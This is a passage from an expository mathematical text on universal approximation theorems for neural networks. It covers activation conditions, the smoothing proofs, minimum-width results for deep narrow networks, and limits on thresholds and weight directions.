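So the network that is more accurate in exact arithmetic is much worse once the units are rounded. If rounding changes each unit by up to δ, it changes the output by up to 8δ/h², while the approximation error is about h²/24. Shrinking h therefore reduces the approximation error but increases the possible rounding error. With three decimal places (δ = 0.0005), the sum of the two is smallest near h = 0.56, so the best error we can guarantee is about 0.026.

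A product of two inputs takes four units. Substituting the approximation of the square into xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4 cancels the constants and leaves

xy ≈ (1/h²)[s(h(x + y)) + s(−h(x + y)) − s(h(x − y)) − s(−h(x − y))].

The error is about h²xy(x² + y²)/12. On the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, it is largest at the corners, where it is 0.039 for h = 0.5 and 0.0017 for h = 0.1. The output weights are 4 and −4 for h = 0.5, and 100 and −100 for h = 0.1. Although an MLP has no multiplying step, this small network approximates multiplication more closely as h shrinks and the output weights grow.

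Higher powers need larger output weights, which grow like 1/h^k for x^k. With h = 0.1, the tenth power needs weights of at least the order of 10^10, which have to cancel almost perfectly. The theorem does not require weights this large. It only guarantees that some network is close to the target, and other networks may have much smaller weights. For example, joining the points of x² at −1, −0.8, −0.6 and so on up to 1 with straight lines gives an error of 0.01 on [−1,1]. This takes a constant and ten ReLU units, with no output weight larger than 1.8 in size. This network is about as accurate as the softplus network for h = 0.5, but has more units and smaller weights.

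### Smoothing a rough σ

The ReLU has a corner at 0 and no second derivative there, so the argument for smooth functions doesn't apply to it directly. Leshno and colleagues deal with such functions by averaging them. Let φ be a bump, meaning an infinitely differentiable function that is zero outside some bounded interval. (It may take negative values.) The convolution of σ and φ is

(σ∗φ)(x) = ∫ σ(x − y) φ(y) dy.

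The convolution σ∗φ is a weighted combination of shifted copies of σ. It has derivatives of every order even if σ has none, because we can differentiate the bump φ instead of σ, so the kth derivative of σ∗φ is σ∗φ^(k).

Softplus is an example of such averaging. It is exactly the convolution of the ReLU with the function e^y/(1 + e^y)², a bell-shaped curve with area 1. This curve is not a bump in the strict sense, because it never reaches zero, but it falls off fast enough for the integral to exist. Softplus units are therefore averages of shifted ReLU units, so the network for x² can also be built from ReLUs.

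Networks can approximate σ∗φ because an integral is a limit of sums. Cut the interval where φ is not zero into m equal parts of length Δ, with endpoints y_1, …, y_m. The sum

Σ_i σ(x − y_i) φ(y_i) Δ

is a network with m units. Each has weight 1, threshold −y_i and output weight φ(y_i)Δ. If σ is continuous, it is uniformly continuous on bounded intervals, so the sum converges uniformly to σ∗φ as m grows.

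If σ has jumps, the sum can approximate the integral poorly on the parts that contain a jump of σ(x − y), and these parts move as x changes. The two conditions on σ limit this error. Given δ > 0, finitely many open intervals of total length δ cover all the discontinuities of σ in the relevant range, and outside them σ is uniformly continuous. If m is large enough, then for every x the parts that touch these intervals have total length at most 5δ. Because σ is locally bounded, they contribute at most a constant times δ to the error. This bound is the same for all x, so the convergence is again uniform. Leshno and colleagues credit this argument to Yoav Benyamini.

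The function that jumps at every rational number shows why the condition is on the closure. Finitely many intervals that cover all the rationals in [0,1] have total length at least 1, so we could not make δ small for this function.

Now suppose that σ∗φ is not a polynomial for some bump φ. The argument for smooth functions then shows that networks with activation σ∗φ are universal. Networks with activation σ can approximate each unit of those networks, so they are universal too. For the ReLU, σ∗φ is not a polynomial for any bump φ with area 1, because it is zero far to the left and a rising straight line far to the right.

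### If every smoothing were a polynomial

In the remaining case, σ∗φ is a polynomial for every bump φ. The proof must then show that σ itself is a polynomial, at least almost everywhere.

It is tempting to take bumps with area 1 on shorter and shorter intervals, so that σ∗φ tends to σ. But a limit of polynomials need not be a polynomial if their degrees keep growing. Weierstrass's theorem says that every continuous function on an interval is such a limit. So the degrees have to be bounded first, and for this Leshno and colleagues use the Baire category theorem. It states that a complete metric space is never a union of countably many closed sets if none of them contains a ball. (Complete means that every sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to each other has a limit in the space.)

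The space here consists of all bumps that are zero outside a fixed interval [a,b]. Let ‖φ‖_n be the sum of the largest absolute values of φ and its first n derivatives. The distance between two bumps φ and ψ is

Σ_n 2^(−n) ‖φ − ψ‖_n / (1 + ‖φ − ψ‖_n), where n runs over 0, 1, 2 and so on.

Two bumps are close in this sense when their values and many of their derivatives are close, and the space is complete under this distance. Let V_k be the set of bumps for which σ∗φ has degree at most k. Each V_k is closed, because a limit of polynomials of degree at most k is also a polynomial of degree at most k. Every bump belongs to some V_k by assumption, so by Baire's theorem one of these sets, say V_m, contains a ball.

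V_m therefore contains every bump on [a,b]. Let φ_0 be the centre of the ball and φ any other bump. For a small enough c > 0, φ_0 + cφ is still in the ball, so both φ_0 + cφ and φ_0 belong to V_m. Since V_m is closed under sums and multiples, it also contains their difference divided by c, which is φ. The same bound m holds on other intervals, because shifting a bump only shifts the polynomial σ∗φ, and a bump on a long interval is a sum of bumps on intervals no longer than [a,b].

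There is also a direct argument that the degrees are bounded. Suppose instead that bumps φ_1, φ_2, … have smoothings of degrees d_1 < d_2 < …, and add the bumps with coefficients that shrink so quickly that the sum is again a bump. Take a difference of order d_j of the sum's smoothing, like the combination of four values that separated x³ from the quadratics. The terms before φ_j contribute zero because their degrees are lower, and the φ_j term contributes a nonzero number. The later terms cannot cancel this number if their coefficients are small enough. The smoothing of the sum therefore has nonzero differences of arbitrarily high order, so it is not a polynomial, contrary to the assumption.

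Because the degrees are bounded by m, we can now take a limit. As φ runs through nonnegative bumps with area 1 on intervals that shrink to 0, σ∗φ tends to σ at every point where σ is continuous. Each σ∗φ is a polynomial of degree at most m, and if such polynomials converge at more than m points, their coefficients converge too. So σ equals a polynomial of degree at most m wherever it is continuous, which is almost everywhere. This contradicts the assumption that σ is not a polynomial, which completes the proof.

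### Shorter routes

Leshno and colleagues called the bound on the degrees a "folklore" result and mentioned that it has other proofs, but they were surprised not to find it in the literature. Schwartz's proof by contradiction establishes the theorem itself without Baire's theorem, and Pinkus gives a version of it for continuous σ. The power x^k in that proof depends only on the measure, not on the bump φ, so the kth derivative of σ∗φ is zero for every φ and a single bound on the degrees holds from the start. Unlike the earlier proof, this one does not produce a network.

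A second shortcut for continuous σ uses Schwartz's deep 1947 theory of mean-periodic functions, the functions whose shifted copies do not span a dense set. Leshno and colleagues point out that, by this theory, if σ is not a polynomial, the closure of the linear combinations of its shifts σ(x + b) contains a function e^(λx) cos νx, with λ and ν not both zero. This function is smooth and not a polynomial, so the argument for smooth functions finishes the proof without any convolution.

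If σ has a simple jump, the theorem can be proved without smoothing or Schwartz's theory. Suppose σ is continuous near 0 except at 0 itself, where its left and right limits differ. On a bounded interval, the unit σ(wx) with a small positive w depends only on σ near 0. As w shrinks, the unit therefore tends uniformly to one constant for x < 0 and to another for x > 0. Subtracting a constant and rescaling turns this limit into the step function, and sums of shifted and scaled steps approximate every continuous function of one variable. Here small weights magnify a jump that σ already has, whereas Cybenko used large weights to make a sigmoid approximate a step.

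## Which activation functions qualify, and does depth change the answer?

Almost every activation function in common use makes shallow networks universal, because almost none is a polynomial. Adding a fixed number of layers doesn't change which continuous activation functions qualify. But if the width is fixed and the depth can grow without limit, x² now qualifies, while the step function no longer does.

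### Common activation functions

A nonconstant polynomial has derivatives of every order and tends to +∞ or −∞ in each direction. So a function is not a polynomial if it has a jump or a corner, or if it is not constant but stays bounded in one direction. By this test, every function in the table except x² is nonpolynomial. In the GELU formula, Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The last column, which follows from a theorem discussed below, gives the order of derivatives that shallow networks can approximate along with the target's values.

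| Activation function | Formula | Universal with one hidden layer? | Reason | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | H(t) | yes | jump at 0 | none |
| Logistic sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−t)) | yes | bounded | any order |
| Tanh | (e^t − e^(−t))/(e^t + e^(−t)) | yes | bounded | any order |
| ReLU | max{0, t} | yes | corner at 0 | none |
| Leaky ReLU | max{t, 0.01t} | yes | corner at 0 | none |
| GELU | tΦ(t) | yes | tends to 0 at −∞ | any order |
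| Sine | sin t | yes | bounded | any order |
| Exponential | e^t | yes | tends to 0 at −∞ | any order |
| Square | t² | no | polynomial | none |

For some of these functions, universality has a shorter proof. Since tanh(t) = 2σ(2t) − 1, where σ is the sigmoid, tanh and sigmoid networks compute the same functions, so a proof for one covers both. For the exponential, e^a · e^b = e^(a+b), so the product of two shallow networks is again a shallow network, and the Stone–Weierstrass theorem applies directly.

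Hutter also lists the logit, ln(t/(1 − t)), which is defined only for t between 0 and 1. It still works if the network keeps the input of every unit in that range, because the theorem's conditions on σ have to hold on only one interval.

### How irregular σ may be

Shallow networks are universal if σ has derivatives of every order on some interval and does not equal a polynomial there. For example, σ could equal sin t for 0 < t < 1 and take any values elsewhere. The values elsewhere don't matter because the proof for smooth functions uses only weights close to 0, which keep wx + b close to b for every input in the compact set. The ReLU does not meet this condition. It is smooth on [1,2], but it equals t there, and any interval on which it is not a polynomial has 0 inside it, where the ReLU is not smooth.

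A still weaker condition in Hutter's list is that σ is bounded and Riemann integrable on some interval and, again, does not equal a polynomial almost everywhere on that interval. Riemann integrable means that sums over increasingly fine partitions converge to the integral, whichever point in each part is used to evaluate the function. The smoothing step of the proof needs this convergence because it replaces the integral σ∗φ with such sums.

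This condition covers a function that the 1993 theorem excludes, the one that jumps up by 1/2^k at the kth rational number. The function is Riemann integrable on any bounded interval because the jumps after the first N add up to only 1/2^N, and the subintervals of a fine partition that contain the first N jumps have a small total length. In general, a bounded function on a bounded interval is Riemann integrable when its set of discontinuities has measure zero, even if the closure of that set does not.

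### Average error and derivatives

If networks with a continuous σ can approximate every continuous function uniformly on a compact set K, they can also approximate every function in L^p(μ) for any finite measure μ on K. This is because a network within ε of a continuous target everywhere on K has L^p error at most ε μ(K)^(1/p), and continuous functions are dense in L^p(μ). The measure may put mass on single points, a case that the corollary of Leshno and colleagues excludes. For such measures, however, a polynomial σ can also work. If the only inputs are 0, 1/2 and 1, networks with σ(t) = t² can match every target exactly, because a quadratic can take any three values at three points.

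In some applications, such as physics, the network's derivatives must also be close to those of the target. Hornik's 1991 theorem covers derivatives up to order m if σ is m times continuously differentiable, bounded and nonconstant. Hutter gives a version in which σ can be unbounded, as long as it is not a polynomial.

For example, when h = 0.1, the softplus network for x² has errors on [−1,1] of at most 0.0017 in the first derivative and 0.005 in the second. A ReLU network cannot approximate the second derivative of x², which is 2, because its own second derivative is 0 between its bends. It can approximate the first derivative except at the bends. If straight lines join points on the graph of x² whose x-values are 0.2 apart, their slopes are within 0.2 of 2x, and closer spacing reduces this error.

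### Inputs other than lists of numbers

Hutter notes that the theorem also holds if a continuous one-to-one map φ first transforms the input. On a compact set, such a map has a continuous inverse, so approximating f(x) is the same as approximating a continuous function of φ(x).

The inputs can also come from a topological vector space, a space whose elements can be added and scaled continuously. For example, an input might be a continuous function u on [0,1]. A hidden unit is then σ(ℓ(u) + b), where ℓ is a continuous linear functional such as u(1/2) or the integral of u. Suppose that for any two distinct inputs some ℓ takes different values, as the Hahn–Banach theorem guarantees in most spaces used in analysis. Then linear combinations of the functions e^(ℓ(u)) form an algebra that separates points, so they are dense in the continuous functions on every compact set. On such a set ℓ(u) stays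 in a bounded interval, where a one-input network with any continuous nonpolynomial σ can approximate e^t. Every such σ is therefore universal here too. The 2025 paper *On shallow feedforward neural networks with inputs from a topological space* considers more general spaces, which need not have an addition operation.

### Fixed depth

If σ is a polynomial of degree k, a second hidden layer raises the maximum degree from k to k², and L layers give degree at most k^L, whatever the width. With σ(x) = x², ten layers can reach degree 1,024, but for some continuous functions the error still can't fall below a fixed positive bound. Two layers give degree at most 4, so the maximum error in approximating x⁵ on [−1,1] is at least 1/16.

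A continuous nonpolynomial σ stays universal at every fixed depth. As Kidger and Lyons (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Deep Narrow Networks*, point out, the extra layers only have to pass their inputs on. If σ has a nonzero derivative at a point α, one unit can do this approximately:

[σ(hx + α) − σ(α)] / (hσ′(α)) ≈ x for small h.

### Fixed width and unlimited depth

Kidger and Lyons then limited the width and let the depth grow. They showed that networks with n inputs, m outputs, n + m + 2 units in each hidden layer and any number of layers are universal if σ is continuous, not affine, and continuously differentiable with a nonzero derivative at some point. Every function in the table except the step function meets these conditions, including t².

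If σ is not a polynomial, n + m + 1 units per layer are enough. In each layer, n units store the inputs and m units store running totals for the outputs, using the approximation of x above. The remaining unit computes one hidden unit of a shallow network, and the next layer adds the result to the totals. A shallow network with two inputs, one output and 20 hidden units becomes a network with about 20 layers of four units. The stored values become slightly less accurate in each layer, so a deeper network needs a smaller h.

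For σ(t) = t², shallow networks cannot approximate every function, so the deep network has to build polynomials instead. Each layer has n + m + 2 units, two of which are free for multiplication. If p is the product so far, these two units compute (p + x_i)² and (p − x_i)², which give p·x_i by the earlier formula for xy. Repeating this step gives any monomial, and the running totals add the monomials up. Because the depth is unlimited, the polynomials can have any degree.

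Kidger and Lyons also showed how to save one unit in this case. While the network computes the other outputs, the unit reserved for the first output helps with the multiplication. For the first output itself, they rewrite the polynomial so that it needs no running total, for example x_1² + x_1x_2 = x_1²(1 + x_2/x_1). The division uses the product

1/x = (2 − x)(1 + (1 − x)²)(1 + (1 − x)⁴)…, for 0 < x < 2,

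which again requires only squares and products. At x = 1.5, three factors give 0.664, and the correct value is 0.667. The smaller width also works for any other polynomial σ that has a point where σ′ is zero and σ″ is not. The cube t³ has no such point, so for it the theorem gives only n + m + 2.

The differentiability condition is sufficient but not necessary. Kidger and Lyons give the example σ(t) = sin t + w(t)e^(−t), where w is bounded and continuous but nowhere differentiable. This σ is also nowhere differentiable, but width n + m + 1 is still enough because σ(t) approaches sin t as t grows.

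The step function, by contrast, does not give universal approximation at any fixed width. If the first hidden layer has w step units, that layer's output is one of at most 2^w lists of zeros and ones. Later layers depend only on this list, so the whole network takes at most 2^w values. Its maximum error in approximating the function x on [0,1] is therefore at least 1/2^(w+1), however deep it is.

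### Why a network can be too narrow

The minimum width is the smallest width at which networks of unlimited depth are universal. For ReLU networks with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, Hanin and Sellke (2017) proved in *Approximating Continuous Functions by ReLU Nets of Minimal Width* that it is at least d_in + 1 and at most d_in + d_out, so for one output it is exactly d_in + 1.

Their construction needs no separate computing unit, because a ReLU can update an output directly. If y is the current output and ℓ(x) is an affine function of the inputs, then

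max{y, ℓ(x)} = ℓ(x) + ReLU(y − ℓ(x)),

and a similar formula gives the minimum. The ReLU also stores the inputs exactly, once a shift has made them positive. Hanin and Sellke showed that repeated maxima and minima are enough to approximate any continuous function. They start with a constant on a small ball and extend the approximation outwards one small piece at a time.

To see why d_in units are too few, take two inputs and let the target be the distance from the centre of a disc of radius 1, which is 0 at the centre and 1 on the rim. Suppose that each hidden layer has two units, that σ is continuous and strictly increasing, and that the weight matrices are invertible. Then the hidden layers map the plane into itself continuously and one-to-one, so they can stretch and bend the disc but cannot tear or fold it. The rim becomes a closed loop with the centre still inside it.

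The output is an affine function of the position on the stretched sheet. If the error were less than 1/2 everywhere, the output would be above 1/2 on the whole loop and below 1/2 at the centre. A straight line would then separate the loop from a point inside it, which is impossible. So the error is at least 1/2, which is no better than using the constant 1/2. With a third unit, the sheet can leave the plane and form a bowl whose height at each point is the target value.

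A network's hidden layers may not be one-to-one, because the ReLU is not strictly increasing and the weight matrices may not be invertible. Chu and Weinkove (2026), in *The minimal width of neural networks and immersions of real projective space*, solve both problems for every continuous monotone σ. They change the activation and the weights slightly, which makes the hidden layers one-to-one while barely changing the output. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) obtains the bound d_in + 1 for the same activations without approximating the network by one-to-one maps.

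The argument does not apply if σ can fold the sheet, as σ(t) = t² does. One layer of two such units computes x_1² + x_2², which also has closed contours around the centre. Skip connections avoid the problem too. If every hidden layer receives the original input and feeds directly into the output, ReLU networks of width 1 are universal, as Hanin and Sellke observe, because each layer can hold one unit of a shallow network.

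### Several outputs

With more than one output, the minimum width is still unknown in most cases. Li, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Width of Leaky-ReLU Neural Networks for Uniform Universal Approximation*, claimed that for the leaky ReLU it is always max{d_in + 1, d_out}, plus 1 if d_out = d_in + 1. This formula is wrong. For example, it gives 4 for two inputs and four outputs, but Kim, Min and Park (2023), in *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain*, proved that the width must be at least d_out + 1 whenever d_in < d_out ≤ 2d_in, which is 5 in this case.

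Hwang (2023), in *Minimum Width for Deep, Narrow MLP*, pointed out the contradiction and proved that a network with two inputs and two outputs needs width 4, not the 3 given by the formula. The revised version of the paper by Li and colleagues gives max{d_in, d_out} + Δ instead, where Δ is the number of extra dimensions needed to approximate continuous functions by smooth invertible maps. This restates the problem in terms of topology but doesn't solve it. The old formula still appears in the 2026 survey by Mukherjee and Talukdar.

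Hwang's example has two inputs and two outputs. The target takes the point at angle θ on the unit circle to the point at angle 2θ, so opposite points x and −x go to the same place. Suppose that three units per layer were enough. Then, after a tiny change, the network would be a one-to-one map into three-dimensional space, with the two outputs as its first two coordinates and a third coordinate h.

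If the outputs matched the target exactly, h would have to take different values at x and −x for every x on the circle. But h(x) − h(−x) changes sign as x moves halfway round the circle, so it is zero somewhere, and there h takes the same value at both points. For approximate outputs, the proof uses a ring around the circle and a more careful version of the same argument.

Chu and Weinkove extended this argument from circles to spheres. Their proof requires a smooth map from the unit sphere in d_in-dimensional space into that space that sends opposite points to the same point and has an injective derivative everywhere. Such maps exist exactly when d_in is 2, 3, 4, 7 or 8. In those dimensions, the minimum width for the ReLU and the leaky ReLU is d_in + d_out for every d_out up to d_in.

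When there are many outputs, the width can be much smaller than d_in + d_out. Hwang proved the upper bound max{2d_in + 1, d_out} for the leaky ReLU, allowing its slope to differ between layers. The bound is 1 larger for the ReLU and 2 larger for other continuous nonpolynomial activations with a nonzero derivative at some point. The proof uses the fact that, with at least 2d_in + 1 dimensions available, a tiny change can make any continuous map one-to-one. Yang, Zhou and Zhou (2025), in *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation*, extended the leaky ReLU's bound to the ELU and SELU, two smooth or nearly smooth relatives of the ReLU. They also showed that the minimum width for softplus is between d_in + 1 and d_in + d_out.

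The table lists the cases in which these results determine the minimum width for the leaky ReLU.

| Outputs | Minimum width |
|---|---|
| d_out = 1 | d_in + 1 |
| d_out ≤ d_in, with d_in = 2, 3, 4, 7 or 8 | d_in + d_out |
| d_out = 2d_in | 2d_in + 1 |
| d_out > 2d_in | d_out |

The table does not cover networks with five inputs and five outputs. Fixing one input and ignoring one output turns such a network into one with four inputs and four outputs, so its width must be at least 8. A width of 10 is enough. Chu and Weinkove do not expect the minimum width to be d_in + d_out for every d_out ≤ d_in, but they have no counterexample.

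### Narrower networks for average error

If only the average error matters, the topological obstacles disappear. In the disc example, a network of width 2 can be wrong along a thin channel from the centre to the rim and nearly right everywhere else. The largest error stays at 1/2 or more, but the average error shrinks as the channel narrows.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum width for universal approximation using squashable activation functions*, proved that the minimum width for L^p error on the unit cube is max{d_in, d_out} unless d_in = d_out = 1, so two inputs and two outputs need width 2 instead of 4. The result covers the leaky ReLU and every nonaffine analytic σ (one that equals a convergent power series near each point), including the sigmoid, the sine, the exponential and t². If d_in = d_out = 1, a monotone σ needs width 2, because every width-1 network with a monotone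 σ is monotone.

The proof requires that networks of width 1 can approximate both the function x and an increasing step function, except near its jump. For σ(t) = t², two layers of width 1 compute 1 − (1 − x²)² = 2x² − x⁴. This function increases on [0,1] and leaves 0, 1 and about 0.618 unchanged. Applying it repeatedly moves numbers in [0,1] below 0.618 towards 0 and those above it towards 1. Five rounds take 0.5 to 0.02 and 0.7 to 0.98.

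For the ReLU, Kim, Min and Park had already found the same minimum width on the unit cube, which is 2 for one input and one output. On the whole space the minimum is max{d_in + 1, d_out}, so a bounded region can require one unit fewer. No activation function allows a width below max{d_in, d_out}, for either kind of error. Rochau, Chan and Gottschalk (2024) credit this bound to Yongqiang Cai in *New advances in universal approximation with neural networks of minimal width*. Cai also showed that networks with both ReLU units and units that round down to a whole number need only width max{2, d_in, d_out} to make the largest deviation arbitrarily small. Rounding down has jumps, so these networks can compute discontinuous functions.

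## What happens when weights or thresholds are restricted?

In Pinkus's theorem, every hidden unit can have any weight vector and any threshold. Some networks have no thresholds, connect each hidden unit to only some of the inputs, or keep their weights small. Keeping the weights small does surprisingly little harm, but if a network has no thresholds, or its weight vectors are limited to too few directions, some error can remain however many hidden units it has.

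### Networks without thresholds

Without a threshold, a hidden unit is σ(w·x), and which functions the network can no longer approximate depends on σ. Leshno and colleagues use the sine as an example. Since sin(−t) = −sin t, every sum of units sin(w·x) is odd: f(−x) = −f(x). An odd function is 0 at 0, where cos x is 1, so the error in approximating cos x is at least 1. A threshold of π/2 removes this error, because sin(x + π/2) = cos x.

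The logistic sigmoid has a similar defect, because σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1. With one input and no thresholds, every sigmoid network f satisfies f(1) + f(−1) − 2f(0) = 0. For x², the same expression equals 2. If f is within ε of x² on [−1,1], the two values can differ by at most 4ε, so ε must be at least 1/2. The constant function 1/2 achieves this error.

With an exponential activation function, restricting the thresholds doesn't reduce the set of functions a network can represent. Since e^(w·x + b) = e^b · e^(w·x), a threshold only rescales the output weight, which is already adjustable.

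Power series explain the difference between the sine and the exponential. In the proof for smooth σ, a network approximates x^k multiplied by σ^(k)(b), and without thresholds b has to be 0. If σ is entire (given everywhere by one power series), networks with one input can therefore approximate the same functions as linear combinations of the powers in that series. The exponential's series contains every power, but the sine's contains only the odd ones. Leshno and colleagues mention that there is an exact condition for entire functions. For one input, this condition follows from a theorem of Müntz: the series must have a constant term, and the reciprocals of its positive even exponents and of its odd exponents must both have infinite sums. A series can meet this condition even if many powers are missing.

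### ReLU networks without thresholds

For λ ≥ 0, ReLU(λt) = λ ReLU(t). A ReLU network without thresholds therefore satisfies f(λx) = λf(x) at any depth, a property called positive homogeneity. *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* (2019) concludes that if all thresholds start at zero, training has to change them for almost any interesting target. With one input, a network without thresholds has only two slopes, one on each side of 0, as *Lottery Tickets with Nonzero Biases* (2021) proves by induction on the layers. On [0,1] its graph is a straight line through the origin. The closest such line to x² is about 0.83x, with a maximum error of about 0.17.

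Some targets are themselves positively homogeneous. For example, when a signal is recovered from linear measurements, doubling the signal doubles the measurements. A shallow ReLU network without thresholds cannot approximate all such targets. Because ReLU(t) = t/2 + |t|/2, the difference f(x) − f(−x) is linear for every such network. For the target max{0, min{x, y}}, this difference is 0 at (1,0) and (0,1) but 1 at (1,1), where a linear function would have to be 0 + 0. These three differences involve six values of the function, so the network must be off by at least 1/6 at one of the six points. Two hidden layers give this target exactly, since min{x, y} = x − ReLU(x − y) and x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

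*Approximating Positive Homogeneous Functions with Scale Invariant Neural Networks* (Bamberger, Heckel and Krahmer, 2023), which builds on earlier work by Tang and colleagues, proves the general result that two hidden layers without thresholds can approximate every continuous positively homogeneous function on the whole space, with an error of at most ε times the length of x. The construction replaces each threshold with a multiple of the input's size, s = |x_1| + … + |x_n|, which the first layer computes. An ordinary shallow network with units ReLU(w_j·x + b_j) approximates the target where s = 1, and the second layer uses these units with b_j·s in place of b_j. The resulting network is positively homogeneous and agrees with the shallow network where s = 1, so scaling x by a positive factor scales the error by the same factor.

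Bamberger and colleagues also showed a limit on how well a network with one hidden layer can recover a signal from m linear measurements. If the signal has n entries and only one is nonzero, the relative error is at least √(1 − m/n) for some signals, or about 0.87 for 25 measurements of 100 entries. Thresholds do not help, because the bound covers signals of every size and a fixed threshold is negligible for large signals.

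Removing thresholds may not matter on real data. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020) constructs a two-class problem on which a kind of shallow network without learned thresholds is wrong with probability above 1/4 at any width, but on standard image datasets these networks classified about as well as networks with thresholds. An easy way to restore thresholds is to add an input that always equals 1, since its weight in each unit acts as a threshold.

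### How much freedom do thresholds need?

One threshold shared by all units can be enough. A threshold of π/4 works for the sine because none of the sine's derivatives is zero there, so the network can approximate every power of x. A threshold of 1 works for the ReLU, but −1 does not. The unit ReLU(wx + 1) bends at −1/w, which can be any point except 0. But ReLU(wx − 1) is 0 at x = 0 for every w, so sums of such units can't approximate a function that is nonzero there.

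The opposite restriction fixes the weight at 1 and lets only the thresholds vary, again with one input. *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks* shows that this is enough if σ is continuous, bounded and nonconstant and has a limit at +∞ or −∞, like the sigmoid. It is not enough for the sine, because every sin(x + b) is a linear combination of sin x and cos x. If the weights may vary between 1 and 1.001, every continuous nonpolynomial σ is universal, including the sine. To prove this for the sine, suppose that all these units integrate to zero against a measure on a bounded interval. The measure's Fourier transform is then zero between 1 and 1.001. Since the transform is given by a convergent power series, it is zero everywhere, and so the measure is zero.

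Integer weights and thresholds are enough for some activation functions. Lin and Pinkus, in *Approximation of Multivariate Functions*, credit Chui and Li with this result for continuous sigmoidal σ. It is plausible because σ(kx + l) has its step at −l/k, which can be any fraction, and large k and l make the step steep. Integer weights are not enough for the sine, because every unit then has period 2π and the network takes the same value at 0 and 2π.

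*Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) suggests fixing the thresholds before training. In its experiments with simple fully connected networks, the learned thresholds spread out roughly evenly over an interval. Placing them evenly from the start would leave fewer parameters to train, probably with little loss in performance.

### Two directions are not enough

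Now let the thresholds be free and restrict the directions of the weight vectors. Suppose there are two inputs, x and y, and every weight vector is a multiple of (1,0) or (0,1). Each hidden unit then depends on only one input, and the network has the form g(x) + h(y). For every such function,

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 0,

because each value of g and h appears once with a plus and once with a minus. For xy the same sum is 1. If a network is within δ of xy at the four corners of the unit square, the two sums differ by at most 4δ, so δ is at least 1/4, whatever the width and whatever σ.

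The bound is exact, and a simple method finds the best approximation. For each fixed x, the product xy ranges from 0 to x as y varies, so the best function of x alone is x/2. Subtracting it leaves x(y − 1/2). For each fixed y, this ranges from 0 to y − 1/2, so the best function of y alone is (y − 1/2)/2. Adding the two functions gives the approximation x/2 + y/2 − 1/4, and the error is (x − 1/2)(y − 1/2), whose absolute value is at most 1/4. Pinkus (1997), in *Approximating By Ridge Functions*, describes this method for any number of directions, repeating the steps in turn. With two directions on a rectangle it converges to a best approximation, but with three or more it can stop before reaching one.

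Partial derivatives show the same obstacle. If g and h are smooth, differentiating once in x and once in y (∂x∂y) turns g(x) + h(y) into 0 but xy into 1. The four-corner sum is the integral of ∂x∂y f over the square.

This argument needs some care, because networks may have corners or jumps, and a limit of smooth functions need not be smooth. The solution is to let a smooth bump φ inside the square take the derivatives instead. For smooth f, integrating by parts twice gives

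∫ f · ∂x∂yφ = ∫ φ · ∂x∂y f.

The integral on the left side is defined for every continuous f. It is zero for f = g(x), since integrating ∂x∂yφ over y gives zero for each x, and it is zero for f = h(y) by the same argument with x and y exchanged. A small change in f changes the integral only slightly, so it is also zero for every limit of such networks. Every function these networks can approximate therefore satisfies ∂x∂y f = 0 in this integrated sense. For f = xy, however, the integral equals ∫φ, which is not zero if φ is positive somewhere and never negative.

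### Which sets of directions are enough?

The same reasoning works for any set A of directions. Differentiating g(a·x) with respect to x_i brings out a factor a_i. Let p be a homogeneous polynomial of degree k, meaning that all its terms have degree k, and let p(D) be the differential operator obtained by replacing each a_i in p(a) with the derivative in x_i. Then

p(D) g(a·x) = p(a) g^(k)(a·x).

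If a nonzero homogeneous polynomial p is zero at every a in A, then every sum of ridge functions with directions in A satisfies p(D)f = 0, and so does every limit of such sums. The continuous function f = p(D)φ, where φ is any nonzero smooth bump function, does not satisfy this equation. If it did, ∫ f p(D)φ would be zero, but this integral equals ∫f², which is positive.

Vostrecov and Kreines proved in 1961 that sums of ridge functions with directions in A are dense in the continuous functions on every compact set exactly when no nonzero homogeneous polynomial vanishes on all of A. Pinkus proves that this condition is sufficient by using the powers (a·x)^k, as in the proof that sums of all ridge functions are dense. Every linear functional on the homogeneous polynomials of degree k has the form q(D), where q is one of these polynomials, and q(D)(a·x)^k = k! q(a). So if the powers with a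 in A did not span these polynomials, some nonzero q would vanish on A.

Proposition 2 of the 1993 paper by Leshno and colleagues extends the criterion to networks. Suppose σ satisfies the conditions of their theorem and is not equal to a polynomial almost everywhere. If the weight vectors may be any multiples of the vectors in A and the thresholds are free, the networks are universal exactly when no nonzero homogeneous polynomial vanishes on A. The proof requires no new argument, because hidden units can approximate g(a·x) using only weight vectors that are multiples of a.

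With two inputs, a nonzero homogeneous polynomial of degree k can vanish on at most k lines through the origin, so any infinite set of directions is enough if no two are parallel. A finite set is never enough. For example, adding the direction (1,1) to the first two makes xy available, as ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2, but some polynomials of higher degree remain unavailable. With three inputs, even infinitely many directions can fail, as in the last row of the table.

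| Allowed directions | Polynomial that vanishes on them | Equation for every limit | Target out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0), (0,1) | ab | ∂x∂y f = 0 | xy |
| (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | ab(a − b) | ∂x∂y(∂x − ∂y) f = 0 | x²y |
| (1,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,−1) | ab(a² − b²) | ∂x∂y(∂x² − ∂y²) f = 0 | x³y |
| all (a, b, c) with a² + b² = c² | a² + b² − c² | (∂x² + ∂y² − ∂z²) f = 0 | x² |

The last equation is the wave equation, with z as time, and ridge functions are known as plane waves in the study of that equation. With two inputs and finitely many directions, the differential equation describes the sums of ridge functions completely, because its general solution is a sum of ridge functions with the given directions, as Pinkus notes in *Ridge Functions*. There is no such simple description with three or more inputs.

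Few people noticed the 1961 result, and Lin and Pinkus found that its two-input case had been proved at least three or four times. They also considered networks that can choose new directions for each target but can use at most r of them. However large r is, the functions these networks produce are not dense in the continuous functions on any compact set with nonempty interior.

Whether finitely many weight directions are enough also depends on the set of inputs. For example, xy equals x² on the segment from (0,0) to (1,1), so one direction is enough there. *Notes on ridge functions and neural networks* (2020) characterises, for certain activation functions, the compact sets on which a network with finitely many directions can approximate every continuous function.

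### Units that see several inputs at once

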